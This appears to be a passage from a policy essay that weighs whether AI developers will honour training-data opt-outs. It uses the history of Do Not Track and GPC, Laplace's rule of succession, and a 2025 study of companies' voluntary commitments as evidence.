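DNT is weak evidence about whether companies will change their terms, because few had made a commitment they could later weaken, though Twitter did stop honouring the signal. AI developers' own records are better evidence. Anthropic moved to training by default in 2025, and Microsoft narrowed its promise from past, present and future data to future conversations. Given the incentives, the pressure to make such changes will probably grow as more people opt out. Rewriting the terms is also a much safer way for a developer to get the data than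 breaking them.

The prediction about error is based on GPC, where misplaced code and contradictory privacy strings caused some of the failures. AI developers have better engineers than most websites, but they copy chats into more places than an outsider can check. A fault that lets in extra data doesn't stop the product working, so perhaps nobody will look for it.

The prediction about secret breaches is the hardest to test. The public will hear nothing if it is right, but would probably also hear nothing about many small breaches. The prediction applies only to leading developers, because a small company with no business customers and little money to lose has less to fear from a lawsuit and fewer employees who might report a breach.

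### How much one failed standard can prove

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of what a short record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate:

chance that the next case fails = (failures so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

After one failure in one case, Do Not Track, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 chance that the next voluntary opt-out will fail. Counting P3P and the Network Advertising Initiative's opt-out as failures too raises the chance only to 4/5. Even that is too high, because the rule assumes that the cases are independent. All three asked advertising companies to give up the same kind of income under the same weak US law, so together they provide little more evidence than one case. The rule also assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which the comparison table gives good reason to doubt. Voluntary signals don't always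 fail, since robots.txt worked well enough for search without a general legal duty to follow it.

In 2021, Hils and colleagues drew on the history of DNT to forecast how GPC would fare. They doubted that advertising companies would adopt it and expected them to object that some browsers switched it on by default, but noted that privacy advocates could now rely on new laws. They were right about the reluctance, judging by the cookies that Google and Meta still set in 2026. But in their reported answers, those companies disputed what the signal required of them and did not mention defaults. Many websites began to comply once California's law applied. The companies' financial interests were a better guide to their response than the details of the DNT dispute.

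AI companies' record on other voluntary promises is arguably more relevant than DNT, though also limited. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on safety and transparency commitments made in 2023 and 2024. The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. None of the commitments concerned training opt-outs, and the researchers gave credit only for actions the companies had publicly documented by the end of 2024. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the files that contain a model's parameters, but those that neglected this work would have received the same score as any that did it and had good reasons to keep it confidential.
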